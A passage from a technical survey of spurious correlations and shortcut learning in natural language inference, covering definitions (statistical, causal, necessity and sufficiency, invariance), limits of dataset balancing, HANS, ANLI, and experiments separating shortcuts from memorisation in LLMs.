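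Perfect balance is also an odd thing to expect of reviewers. If they negate the adjective in 10% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, compared with 50% of those with "wasn't". By the statistical definition, "delicious" is then spurious and "wasn't" is not. Few people would call reviewers' tendency not to negate adjectives a bias. A larger grammar would need even more probabilities to balance, so Eisenstein expects that natural data will almost never meet the requirement.

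The statistical test can still narrow the search. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on correlations that are spurious in both senses, and *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts in a similar order. It first takes training examples that contain a cue but don't have the label the cue usually goes with. If the classifier predicts the usual label for these examples more often than it does when the cue is absent, the system then generates altered texts to check the cue's effect. This avoids having to alter texts for every word.

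#### Invariance as a demand on the model

Eisenstein's invariance concerns the correct label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the idea to a model's predictions. Let Z be a property that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

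Ordinary data cannot show whether this holds, because we never see the review that the same person would have written about another dish. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant model has to meet in ordinary data. These depend on what causes what:

- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer decides on a star rating and then explains it, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
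- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

In MNLI, workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues treat the label as the cause. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model, with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other, taking the presence of a negation word as Z. They then measured accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst. The same-label penalty greatly improved this accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the other penalty did not improve it.

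The result supports their claim that the direction of causation matters, but that direction is often debatable. As Eisenstein points out, a writer may start from a label, while an annotator chooses one after reading the text. MNLI has both cases, since its training pairs carry only the label the writer was given, but other workers read the development and test pairs and voted on their labels.

Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic customer might write a longer, more detailed review, which helps other readers more. A model that predicts helpfulness but has to ignore sentiment could not use this link, even though it might be useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a link is spurious.

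### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation shows why demanding invariance can be a mistake. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the name of a director in a film review with the "not" in this pair:

- Premise: The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time.
- Hypothesis: The differential will not grow.

A reader can judge the review without the director's name. But nobody can tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise without knowing that it contains "not". Joshi and colleagues separate such cases with two probabilities, for a feature x and a label y:

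- **Probability of necessity (PN).** Among examples with feature x and label y, how likely is the label to change if something else that fits the context replaces x?
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS).** Among examples with neither x nor y, how likely is the label to become y if we add x?

"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike? An Analysis through a Causal Lens" defines the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability that the feature is sufficient for the label. An irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, has a low PS and a low probability of necessity (PN). The word "not" has a high PN but a low PS, so it counts as spurious even though a perfect model would need it. Both values are averages over contexts, so a feature with a high PN can still be unnecessary in a particular example. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is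 that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", removing "not" doesn't change the label.

Two of the sentence pairs from the first section show what PS measures in NLI. When the premise is that a man is playing a guitar, adding "not" to "The man is making music" turns an entailment into a contradiction. Adding it to "The children are brother and sister" leaves the pair neutral, because the premise about the sandcastle doesn't establish whether they are siblings. If half of all non-contradictions behaved like the first pair and half like the second, the PS of "not" for contradiction and its spuriousness would both be 0.5.

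The PS formula does not always match the everyday meaning of "sufficient". In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, adding "wasn't" to any positive review without it makes the review negative, so its PS for "negative" is 1. Its PS for "positive" is also 1, for the same reason. By this measure, the word is fully sufficient for both labels and not spurious, although "wasn't" by itself reveals nothing about the label. This happens because PS leaves out examples that already have the label. PS for "negative", for example, leaves out "was disappointing", which "wasn't" would make positive. The contrast between necessary and irrelevant features is more reliable because it depends on PN.

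#### What the distinction predicts

If a feature is irrelevant, a model trained on data in which that feature no longer predicts the label should do equally well on examples with and without it. Joshi and colleagues expected this not to hold for necessary features, because these combine with the rest of the sentence in different ways. They tested an irrelevant feature (two exclamation marks added to MNLI hypotheses) and one they consider necessary (the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise). For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa-large on one group of examples and tested it on the other.

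The exclamation marks made little difference. But models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments. Joshi and colleagues suggest the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that the northern part of Canada is cold.

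The experiment shows that balanced labels do not guarantee equal accuracy, but it does not isolate necessity as the reason. The researchers added the exclamation marks themselves, so the groups with and without them were otherwise alike, whereas pairs with high and low overlap differ in many ways. In a further experiment, removing the information about overlap from the model's internal representation greatly reduced its accuracy on the hardest group, while removing the information about exclamation marks did not.

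Other researchers use necessity as the criterion. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how to find concepts in a network's internal activity, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), one kind of spurious pattern is an unnecessary feature of correct answers, such as an irrelevant date that appears in 90% of them. By this standard, the "not" in a contradiction is usually legitimate, whereas Joshi and colleagues count it as spurious because it is not sufficient.

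### Correlations that do not carry over to new data

Many researchers care more about whether a correlation will last than about causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a correlation spurious if we cannot count on it to stay the same in future data. Its example is a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them.

Because future data isn't available, the paper's method compares several training sets, called environments. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Suppose one restaurant site has α = 0.6 and another has α = −0.2, with everything else in the grammar unchanged. Reviews of pizza are then 80% positive on the first site and 40% positive on the second, so no single rule about pizza is best on both, while a rule based on the verdict works equally well on each.

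The method therefore needs environments in which the spurious correlations differ in strength. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, calls this a crucial assumption and deliberately creates such differences between its training sets. Naturally collected data may not have them. In MNLI, for example, the writers' habit of using "not" in contradictions carried over from genre to genre, so it could look like a stable fact about language. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the method can provably fail even with infinitely many environments, and that it sometimes selects an invariant rule that generalises worse.

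*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about predicting which algorithm will perform best on a problem, defines failure to transfer without reference to environments. It splits the input into a core feature c and a spurious feature s, such that

- in training, p(y | c, s) ≠ p(y | c)
- in use, p(y | c, s) = p(y | c).

The spurious feature gives information in training that the core feature lacks, but stops doing so once people use the model. For example, the review "the pizza was a surprise" could be praise or complaint. If the reviewers in the training data like pizza, their preference helps to classify the review, but it stops helping when the model is used on reviews by people who don't like pizza.

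But the definition excludes some classic shortcuts. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the shape of a star or moon determined its label, so its position in the picture gave no further information, even in training. By this definition the position was not spurious, although the network relied on it. The same is true of "pizza" in Eisenstein's grammar, where the verdict determines the label. A learner can rely on a feature because it is easy to learn, even when a better one is available.

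There is evidence that features without a causal role tend to fail in new data. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict whether readers had found a product review helpful. They set separate vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so that only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful and only 30% of negative reviews counted as unhelpful. When they raised both figures to 80% in the test data, the model did worse than guessing. Models with the appropriate penalty for relying on sentiment did better on this test data, but lost some accuracy on data like the training set.

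### Why balancing the data is not enough

If spurious correlations lie in the data, an obvious remedy is to balance the data, by adding, removing or reweighting examples until each feature goes equally often with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot remove every spurious correlation without also removing what the model should learn. They start with four training examples:

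| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can memorise the four word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". To prevent this, we would have to balance word pairs as well, then groups of three words, and so on.

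If we keep balancing up to the length of the longest text, each complete text has to occur equally often with each label, so there is nothing left to learn. Even balancing the pairs in the example above would hide the meaning of "not", which only appears in how words combine. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing has no obvious stopping point, but they leave open whether some intermediate level would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough to learn from.

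Serrano and colleagues weighted the SNLI training examples so that each of 3,866 words would be spread as evenly as possible across the three labels. The average deviation from an even split fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. But the same weights raised the average deviation for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases from 5.9 to 12.2 points.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and found that it was still more accurate when a word came with its usual label than when it came with another. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 10⁻²² without the weights and about 10⁻¹⁴ with them. Networks trained from scratch also showed the gap, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

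These probabilities are strong evidence that a gap exists, but they do not measure its size. The gap may also have causes other than a reliance on single words. Photo captions rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so it makes sense that most SNLI hypotheses with "favorite" are neutral. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may be of poorer quality, and giving a few odd examples more weight does not make them more varied.

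#### Editing examples instead

Another way to balance data is to make small changes to existing examples and label them again. Suppose that 55.6% of the reviews with a certain word are positive, and that editors leave this word in place but change the label of a share s of the reviews, regardless of what the label was. The new share of positive reviews is

0.556(1 − s) + 0.444s.

This is exactly 50% when s = 1/2. When the edits always reverse the label, it is 44.4%, which is just as biased in the other direction. Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in two edited datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the edits changed the label a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost all words fell within the range expected by chance. In the IMDb film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited texts had about as many biased words as the originals. The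 calculation assumes that the edits do not depend on which words a text contains, which Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for human editors.

#### Correlations worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance would be desirable. The right answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, and on whether the conversation is about a television series. Without such context, a listener assumes that the question is about the current president. People likewise assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, although there are exceptions. A model trained on data that balanced out all such regularities would have no defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that social stereotypes are different, because we have a reason to stop a model from using them as defaults even if they are common in the data.

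Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather include more contexts that overturn the defaults, such as negation and sarcasm, and let models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise", although the sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. This single example cannot establish how common the problem is, but it shows how a forced choice between two labels encourages a model to use weak cues. They also favour prompting with few or no examples over fine-tuning on large datasets.

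### Whether a reliable heuristic is spurious

*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes heuristics, which are defaults that usually work, from both spurious correlations and true language understanding. In the paper's example, a model that takes "good" as a sign of a positive review has learned a reasonable heuristic, though it fails with negation or sarcasm. The paper calls a pattern spurious only if it has little or no linguistic basis and is tied to a particular sample.

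Their own case study examines a model that reads summaries of biomedical articles and decides whether one protein modifies another in a certain way. They suspected that it relied on superficial patterns, such as the distance between the two protein names, so they trained small decision trees to predict either the correct labels or the model's outputs from such patterns. On the test set, agreement was 0.55 with the correct labels and 0.73 with the model's outputs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patterns therefore predicted the model's outputs better than they predicted the correct labels.

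On the test set, 62.5% of the modifications that the model reported were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident reports from a much larger collection, only 6 were correct. Elangovan and colleagues accept that the agreement with the tree does not prove what the model relied on, but we would expect this drop in accuracy if it had used word distance. A classifier that relied on "good" would probably lose much less accuracy when applied to a different set of reviews.

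Whether such a heuristic is acceptable depends on why people are testing the model. A company may be satisfied with one that usually works, but reliability cannot show that a model understands reviews, because a rule can be right 95% of the time and still not be the intended one. A model can reasonably use a word like "good" as evidence, as people do, provided it stops relying on that word when the rest of the sentence overrides it.

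A correlation can be reliable even when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so changing the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is spurious in the traditional statistical sense, but someone could use it to predict the tides fairly well for years.

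### The need for human knowledge of the task

Bell and Wang examined how researchers use the word "spurious". They collected 287 papers from across machine learning, including work on images, and recorded the reason or reasons each paper gave for calling a correlation spurious.

| Objection to the correlation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 36% |
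| It leads to harm | 28% |
| A person would not use it for the task | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

The exact shares depend on the search terms and on how Bell and Wang interpreted passages that were sometimes vague. The low share for causality is still striking, because "spurious" traditionally means non-causal in statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that the term describes a relation between the data and what researchers expect of a model, rather than a property of the data alone.

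The formal definitions support this conclusion, since all of them rely on someone's knowledge of the task. The causal definition and the two probabilities of Joshi and colleagues require the correct label of a sentence that is not in the data, which a person usually has to supply. The definition based on failure to transfer depends on which new datasets count. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so counting them all would make every correlation spurious. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which datasets they mean.

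The statistical definition also depends on human judgement, even though a program can calculate z for every word. People have to decide which features are simple enough to test, a choice that Gardner and colleagues call "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". They also make exceptions to the results. They applied the test to phrases such as "with forks" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", where a program has to decide whether the phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun. For the combination of "have" and "of", one answer is almost always right, which gives a high z. They do not count this correlation as an artefact, because they know that English grammar all but requires it.

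Negation is the hardest case for the formal definitions. Many researchers feel that a model should not link "not" to a label, but they don't object to it linking "delicious" to one. The two kinds of word play matching roles in Eisenstein's grammar, and neither the statistical nor the causal definition gives a reason to treat them differently. Eisenstein suggests that researchers may distinguish them because of other tasks, since "not" occurs in every kind of text and ideally each word would be directly informative for only a few labels.

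Researchers do not need a complete theory of a task to call a correlation spurious. Nobody can write down all the rules for deciding whether a film review is positive, but most people would agree that replacing one actor's name with another's should not change the answer. Each such judgement gives researchers a change to make to the text and an answer to expect from the model.

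## Experiments that separate shortcuts, memorised answers and the intended rule

The intended rule for natural language inference (NLI) compares two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so a model that is given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the hypotheses contain cues to the label. In later experiments, researchers make finer changes to the examples so that a shortcut, a memorised answer and the intended rule should lead to different results, and then check which result they get.

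### Classifiers without the premise

A simple classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, compared with a baseline of 34% from always giving the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), by Adam Poliak and others, describes the same test on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, a model without the premise clearly did better than this baseline. In 2025, Román Jaimes repeated the test with ELECTRA-Small, which scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it.

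Some of the cues may come from the instructions given to SNLI's writers, which included the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three sample hypotheses: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). In the finished dataset, Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments, and that many neutral hypotheses contained a purpose clause, like "to catch a stick" in the sample. Other cues probably arose because writers wanted to save time. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs.

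LLMs have similar writing habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI and 88% of a similar dataset written by GPT-4.

A hypothesis-only score measures the cues in a dataset, not how much an ordinary model, which sees both sentences, uses them. Román Jaimes wants it to replace chance as the baseline for NLI, arguing that any score below 61.6% probably comes from cues. But an ordinary model may solve the same examples by comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore retested three ordinary NLI models separately on the "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and the "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that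 it used the cues, but a model that used only the cues would have scored lower than 72.7% on the hard examples.

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a dataset can still contain cues when a hypothesis-only model scores poorly on it. Suppose the two sentences had the same number of words in every entailment pair and in no other pair. Neither sentence alone would reveal the label, but a model given both could identify the entailments by comparing sentence lengths.

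### HANS

Word overlap is a real cue of this kind, because it depends on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI used it in three forms, and built the challenge set HANS to test this. In each example below, the heuristic wrongly gives "entailment".

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that is … | Premise | Hypothesis |
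|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The heuristics work well on MNLI. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could classify these correctly by adding a second shortcut while keeping the first.

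HANS has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Half the templates produce entailments, where the heuristics give the right answer, and half produce non-entailments, where they give the wrong one. The researchers chose the vocabulary so that implausible sentences would not reveal the answer, and used only verbs that appear in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They then tested BERT, which had scored 84% on MNLI.

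| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 4% suggests that a model is consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT did not follow the heuristics everywhere, however. It got 50% on pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", but 0% when subject and object swapped places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

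People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%. Online workers averaged 76%, based on the 95 who remained after the researchers excluded 105 for failing simple control questions. The three heuristics would have produced errors almost only on non-entailments, but the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes had some other cause.

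McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI to test whether the network or the training data caused BERT's errors. BERT then got nearly all of HANS right, so the network was capable of the task. It might have learned only the templates, so they also withheld some templates from training. BERT still reached 93% on one withheld kind of non-entailment, "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" followed by "The senator saw the actor". But it scored 0% on passives that do entail their hypothesis. The other passives in its training data were all non-entailments, so it had probably learned a new shortcut of treating passives as non-entailments.

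### Models that differ only in their random seed

When several rules fit the training data, which one a model learns can depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights and using the same examples each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

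| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Pairs of these models disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the MNLI examples. Their MNLI scores could have differed by up to 6.9 points, but the largest difference among all 100 models was 1.2 points because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. McCoy and colleagues think that training has many end points that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later supporting evidence from Jeevesh Juneja and others, who found that the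 runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that failed lie in separate basins (regions of low error separated by higher error).

The first HANS study's 0% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects came from a single run. Another seed might have produced 66% and left readers with a different impression of BERT. But none of the 100 runs got more than 14% of the misleading subsequence examples right, so the variation is not evidence that some runs found the intended rule.

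### HANS and newer models

Later models have done better, but some still show the same imbalance. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports one result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, of 70.6% on HANS, the average of 98.9% on entailments and 42.3% on non-entailments. A fine-tuned baseline in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS. Since half of the examples are non-entailments, its accuracy was at most 55.3%.

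When that paper also added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input, the models strongly favoured "non-entailment", even for pairs with high overlap. This bias would raise the score on the non-entailment half of HANS, which usually gets the attention. The scores on both halves matter because that increase would not show that the models understood the sentences any better.

These models are small, and their scores do not show how today's strongest models would do. A high score from one of today's models would also be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and the model may have seen its examples in training. Training on examples from the same templates was enough for BERT to master HANS.

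### Finding shortcuts automatically

HANS covers three heuristics that its designers had thought of. *UNMASK*, the 2026 system that compares a classifier's errors with and without a cue, also automates the search for candidates:

1. An LLM reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text.
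2. The system keeps the patterns that are reliably linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Where the classifier seems to overuse that label, an LLM rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another LLM checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the linked label drops reliably, the system concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

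On MNLI, this process ended with ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and the hypothesis's length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a model uses it.

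The last step gives better evidence than a correlation that a model uses a pattern, but it depends on the quality of the rewrites. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right label. A rewrite can change something besides the pattern, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The system also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to express in a line of code, such as those based on a text's topic or style.

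### Hypotheses written to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for models' weaknesses. To build their dataset, ANLI, they gave each worker a short passage and a label, and the worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. If a model labelled the hypothesis correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the worker's label. One passage defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model wrongly took it to entail "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

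In ANLI, workers tried to fool models over three rounds. The first round used a large BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. The next two used groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on data from the earlier rounds. These models were harder to fool, and the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% to between 8% and 9%. Nie and colleagues included test examples from some workers who contributed nothing to the training data, so that a model could not benefit from having learned those workers' habits. Classifiers that were not given the premise did poorly on ANLI.

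A RoBERTa model trained on all of this data scored 53.7% on ANLI and 91.0% on MNLI. Part of that difference arises because the ANLI test set contains only examples that some model got wrong. The BERT model from the first round therefore scores 0% on its own round by design. This makes ANLI a harsh test for models similar to those that workers fooled, but it is still a useful contrast with MNLI because ANLI's hypotheses contain fewer cues.

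### Removing words to tell shortcuts from memory

An LLM may also score highly on MNLI because it remembers the answers, since the dataset has been on the web for years and the test pairs may have been in its pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate recall from shortcuts by corrupting the input. Removing the nouns turns "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and "Some men are playing a sport" into "A with multiple playing" and "Some are playing a". These fragments don't contain enough information to determine whether the first sentence entails the second. A model that still labels such pairs correctly must be recalling the original or using cues that survived.

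The two explanations lead to different predictions. If models recall the answers, damaging the text should lower accuracy less on pairs whose text was in the pretraining data. If models use cues in the hypothesis, it should lower accuracy less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, until the damage removes the cue words.

They tested eight LLMs. Four are open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters). The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, are hosted by their providers. All but Grok 4.7 answered without writing out any reasoning first. They also tested fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa for comparison. They damaged the text in 19 ways, but used ten or fewer of these on each hosted model. Some removed one class of words, such as all nouns or all verbs. Others kept only nouns and verbs, shuffled the words,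 or deleted the premise.

#### How much performance survives

Because the systems start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that each retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_pert is the score on damaged input, s_clean the score on intact input, and c the score from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. R is 100 when the damage causes no loss and 0 when the score falls to chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% with the nouns removed, so R = 100 × 39.5/54.5 ≈ 72.

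Damaged input also pushed the LLMs towards a single answer. With nouns removed from the input, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of the MNLI pairs. Such a model may still score "contradiction" higher on real contradictions than on other pairs, even if "neutral" always scores highest. Where the researchers had the scores for each answer, they therefore subtracted that answer's average score over all pairs before picking the highest. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 49% on MNLI, up from 22%.

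| System, without nouns | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw answers) | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning, raw answers) | 43% | 38% |

Systems that answer directly retained 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. RoBERTa showed the same contrast even though it learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not the test pairs, which is strong evidence against recall as the general explanation.

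#### Signs of contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is hard to measure directly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators.

In the first test, Qwen3.8 had to restore a hidden word. It did so for 56% of MNLI pairs, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the pair, the success rate fell to 29%, about the same as on ANLI.

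The second indicator is based on the least probable words in a text. If a model gives even these words a fairly high probability, it has probably trained on the text. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI showed the strongest signs of being in OLMo 3 32B's training data. Those rounds use passages from Wikipedia, so the model may have trained on the passages but not on the test itself.

For the third, the researchers searched for 13-word sequences in the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of those from MNLI, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. If familiar text protected a model against damage, the model should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI.

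Within each dataset, models did no better on pairs with a familiar premise than on the rest. In seven of 80 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, where about four would be expected by chance, and these seven differences went in both directions. This is good evidence that knowing the source text does not help, but weaker evidence about remembered answers, because a Wikipedia passage does not include the hypothesis or the label. The search also misses reworded copies, which can raise scores too, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on reworded test items.

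The prediction about shortcuts held up better, though not for every model. When nouns were removed from MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. When only nouns and verbs were kept, it lost more on the solvable pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes words such as "not" and "never", which are among MNLI's strongest cues. Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo showed the same pattern. The hosted models mostly did not, and GPT-4o lost more on the solvable pairs.

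#### New pairs that no model had seen

The best evidence comes from 368 new pairs whose premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them, in two styles. The 168 "MNLI-style" pairs followed MNLI's instructions and imitated its examples, while the 148 "cue-free" pairs followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Each of the other 52 pairs consists of an early version of a Wikipedia sentence and a later one. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which every label they gave matched the intended one.

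| Input | MNLI-style pairs | Cue-free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (accuracy) | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Without nouns (R) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs (R) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The figures are ranges over the eight LLMs, except in the last test, which Grok 4.7 did not take. Each model retained more on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were removed, and each model tested retained less on them when the small words were removed. No model can have memorised these pairs, so memorisation cannot explain the pattern. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to missing words on familiar NLI benchmarks comes from shortcuts in the datasets.

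Several details limit how much of the robustness the known cues explain. Without nouns, the models still kept 37–57% on the cue-free pairs, compared with 14–29% on ANLI. Either ANLI's longer passages and harder inferences account for some of its contrast with MNLI, or the cue-free pairs contain unidentified cues. The new MNLI-style pairs also exaggerated MNLI's cues, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

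The experiment also does not show that the models rely on shortcuts when the input is intact. A model that receives "Some are playing a" has little to use except cues. All eight LLMs scored at least 93% on intact cue-free pairs, so they can label such pairs without the usual cues. MNLI is less informative because a model could label many of its pairs correctly with or without shortcuts.

Robustness can also come from facts a model has already learned, rather than from shortcuts. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, each with passages that contain the evidence. Five LLMs kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on its yes/no questions when the passages were removed. The wording of the questions gave almost no clue to the answers, so the models had probably learned the biomedical facts during training.

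#### The model that reasons first

Grok 4.7, which writes out reasoning before it answers, retained nearly as much without nouns on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This might mean that reasoning makes a model depend less on a benchmark's cues, but the evidence is thin because Grok answered only 400 items per task. An accuracy near 50% on 400 items has a margin of about ±5 points, or about ±13 points of R for Grok on MNLI.

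Grok also returned no scores for its answers, so the researchers could not correct for a preference for one label. Omitting this correction would have cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI by more than half, and it could have hidden part of Grok's contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Mistral Large 3, also scored on raw answers, kept only about one and a half times as much on MNLI as on ANLI by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's figures, although they write that every system except Grok kept at least twice as much. On the new pairs, Grok, like the other systems, kept more in MNLI style (50%) than without cues (42%).

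### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Tests that remove words leave even a perfect reader with too little information. Other tests keep all the information but change a convention, so that a remembered answer is wrong but a general skill still gives the right one. The best-known are in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and others. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the idea with a function f_w that maps inputs to outputs under a set of assumptions w. Wu and colleagues keep the task f and the inputs, replace the usual assumptions with others, and compare the scores.

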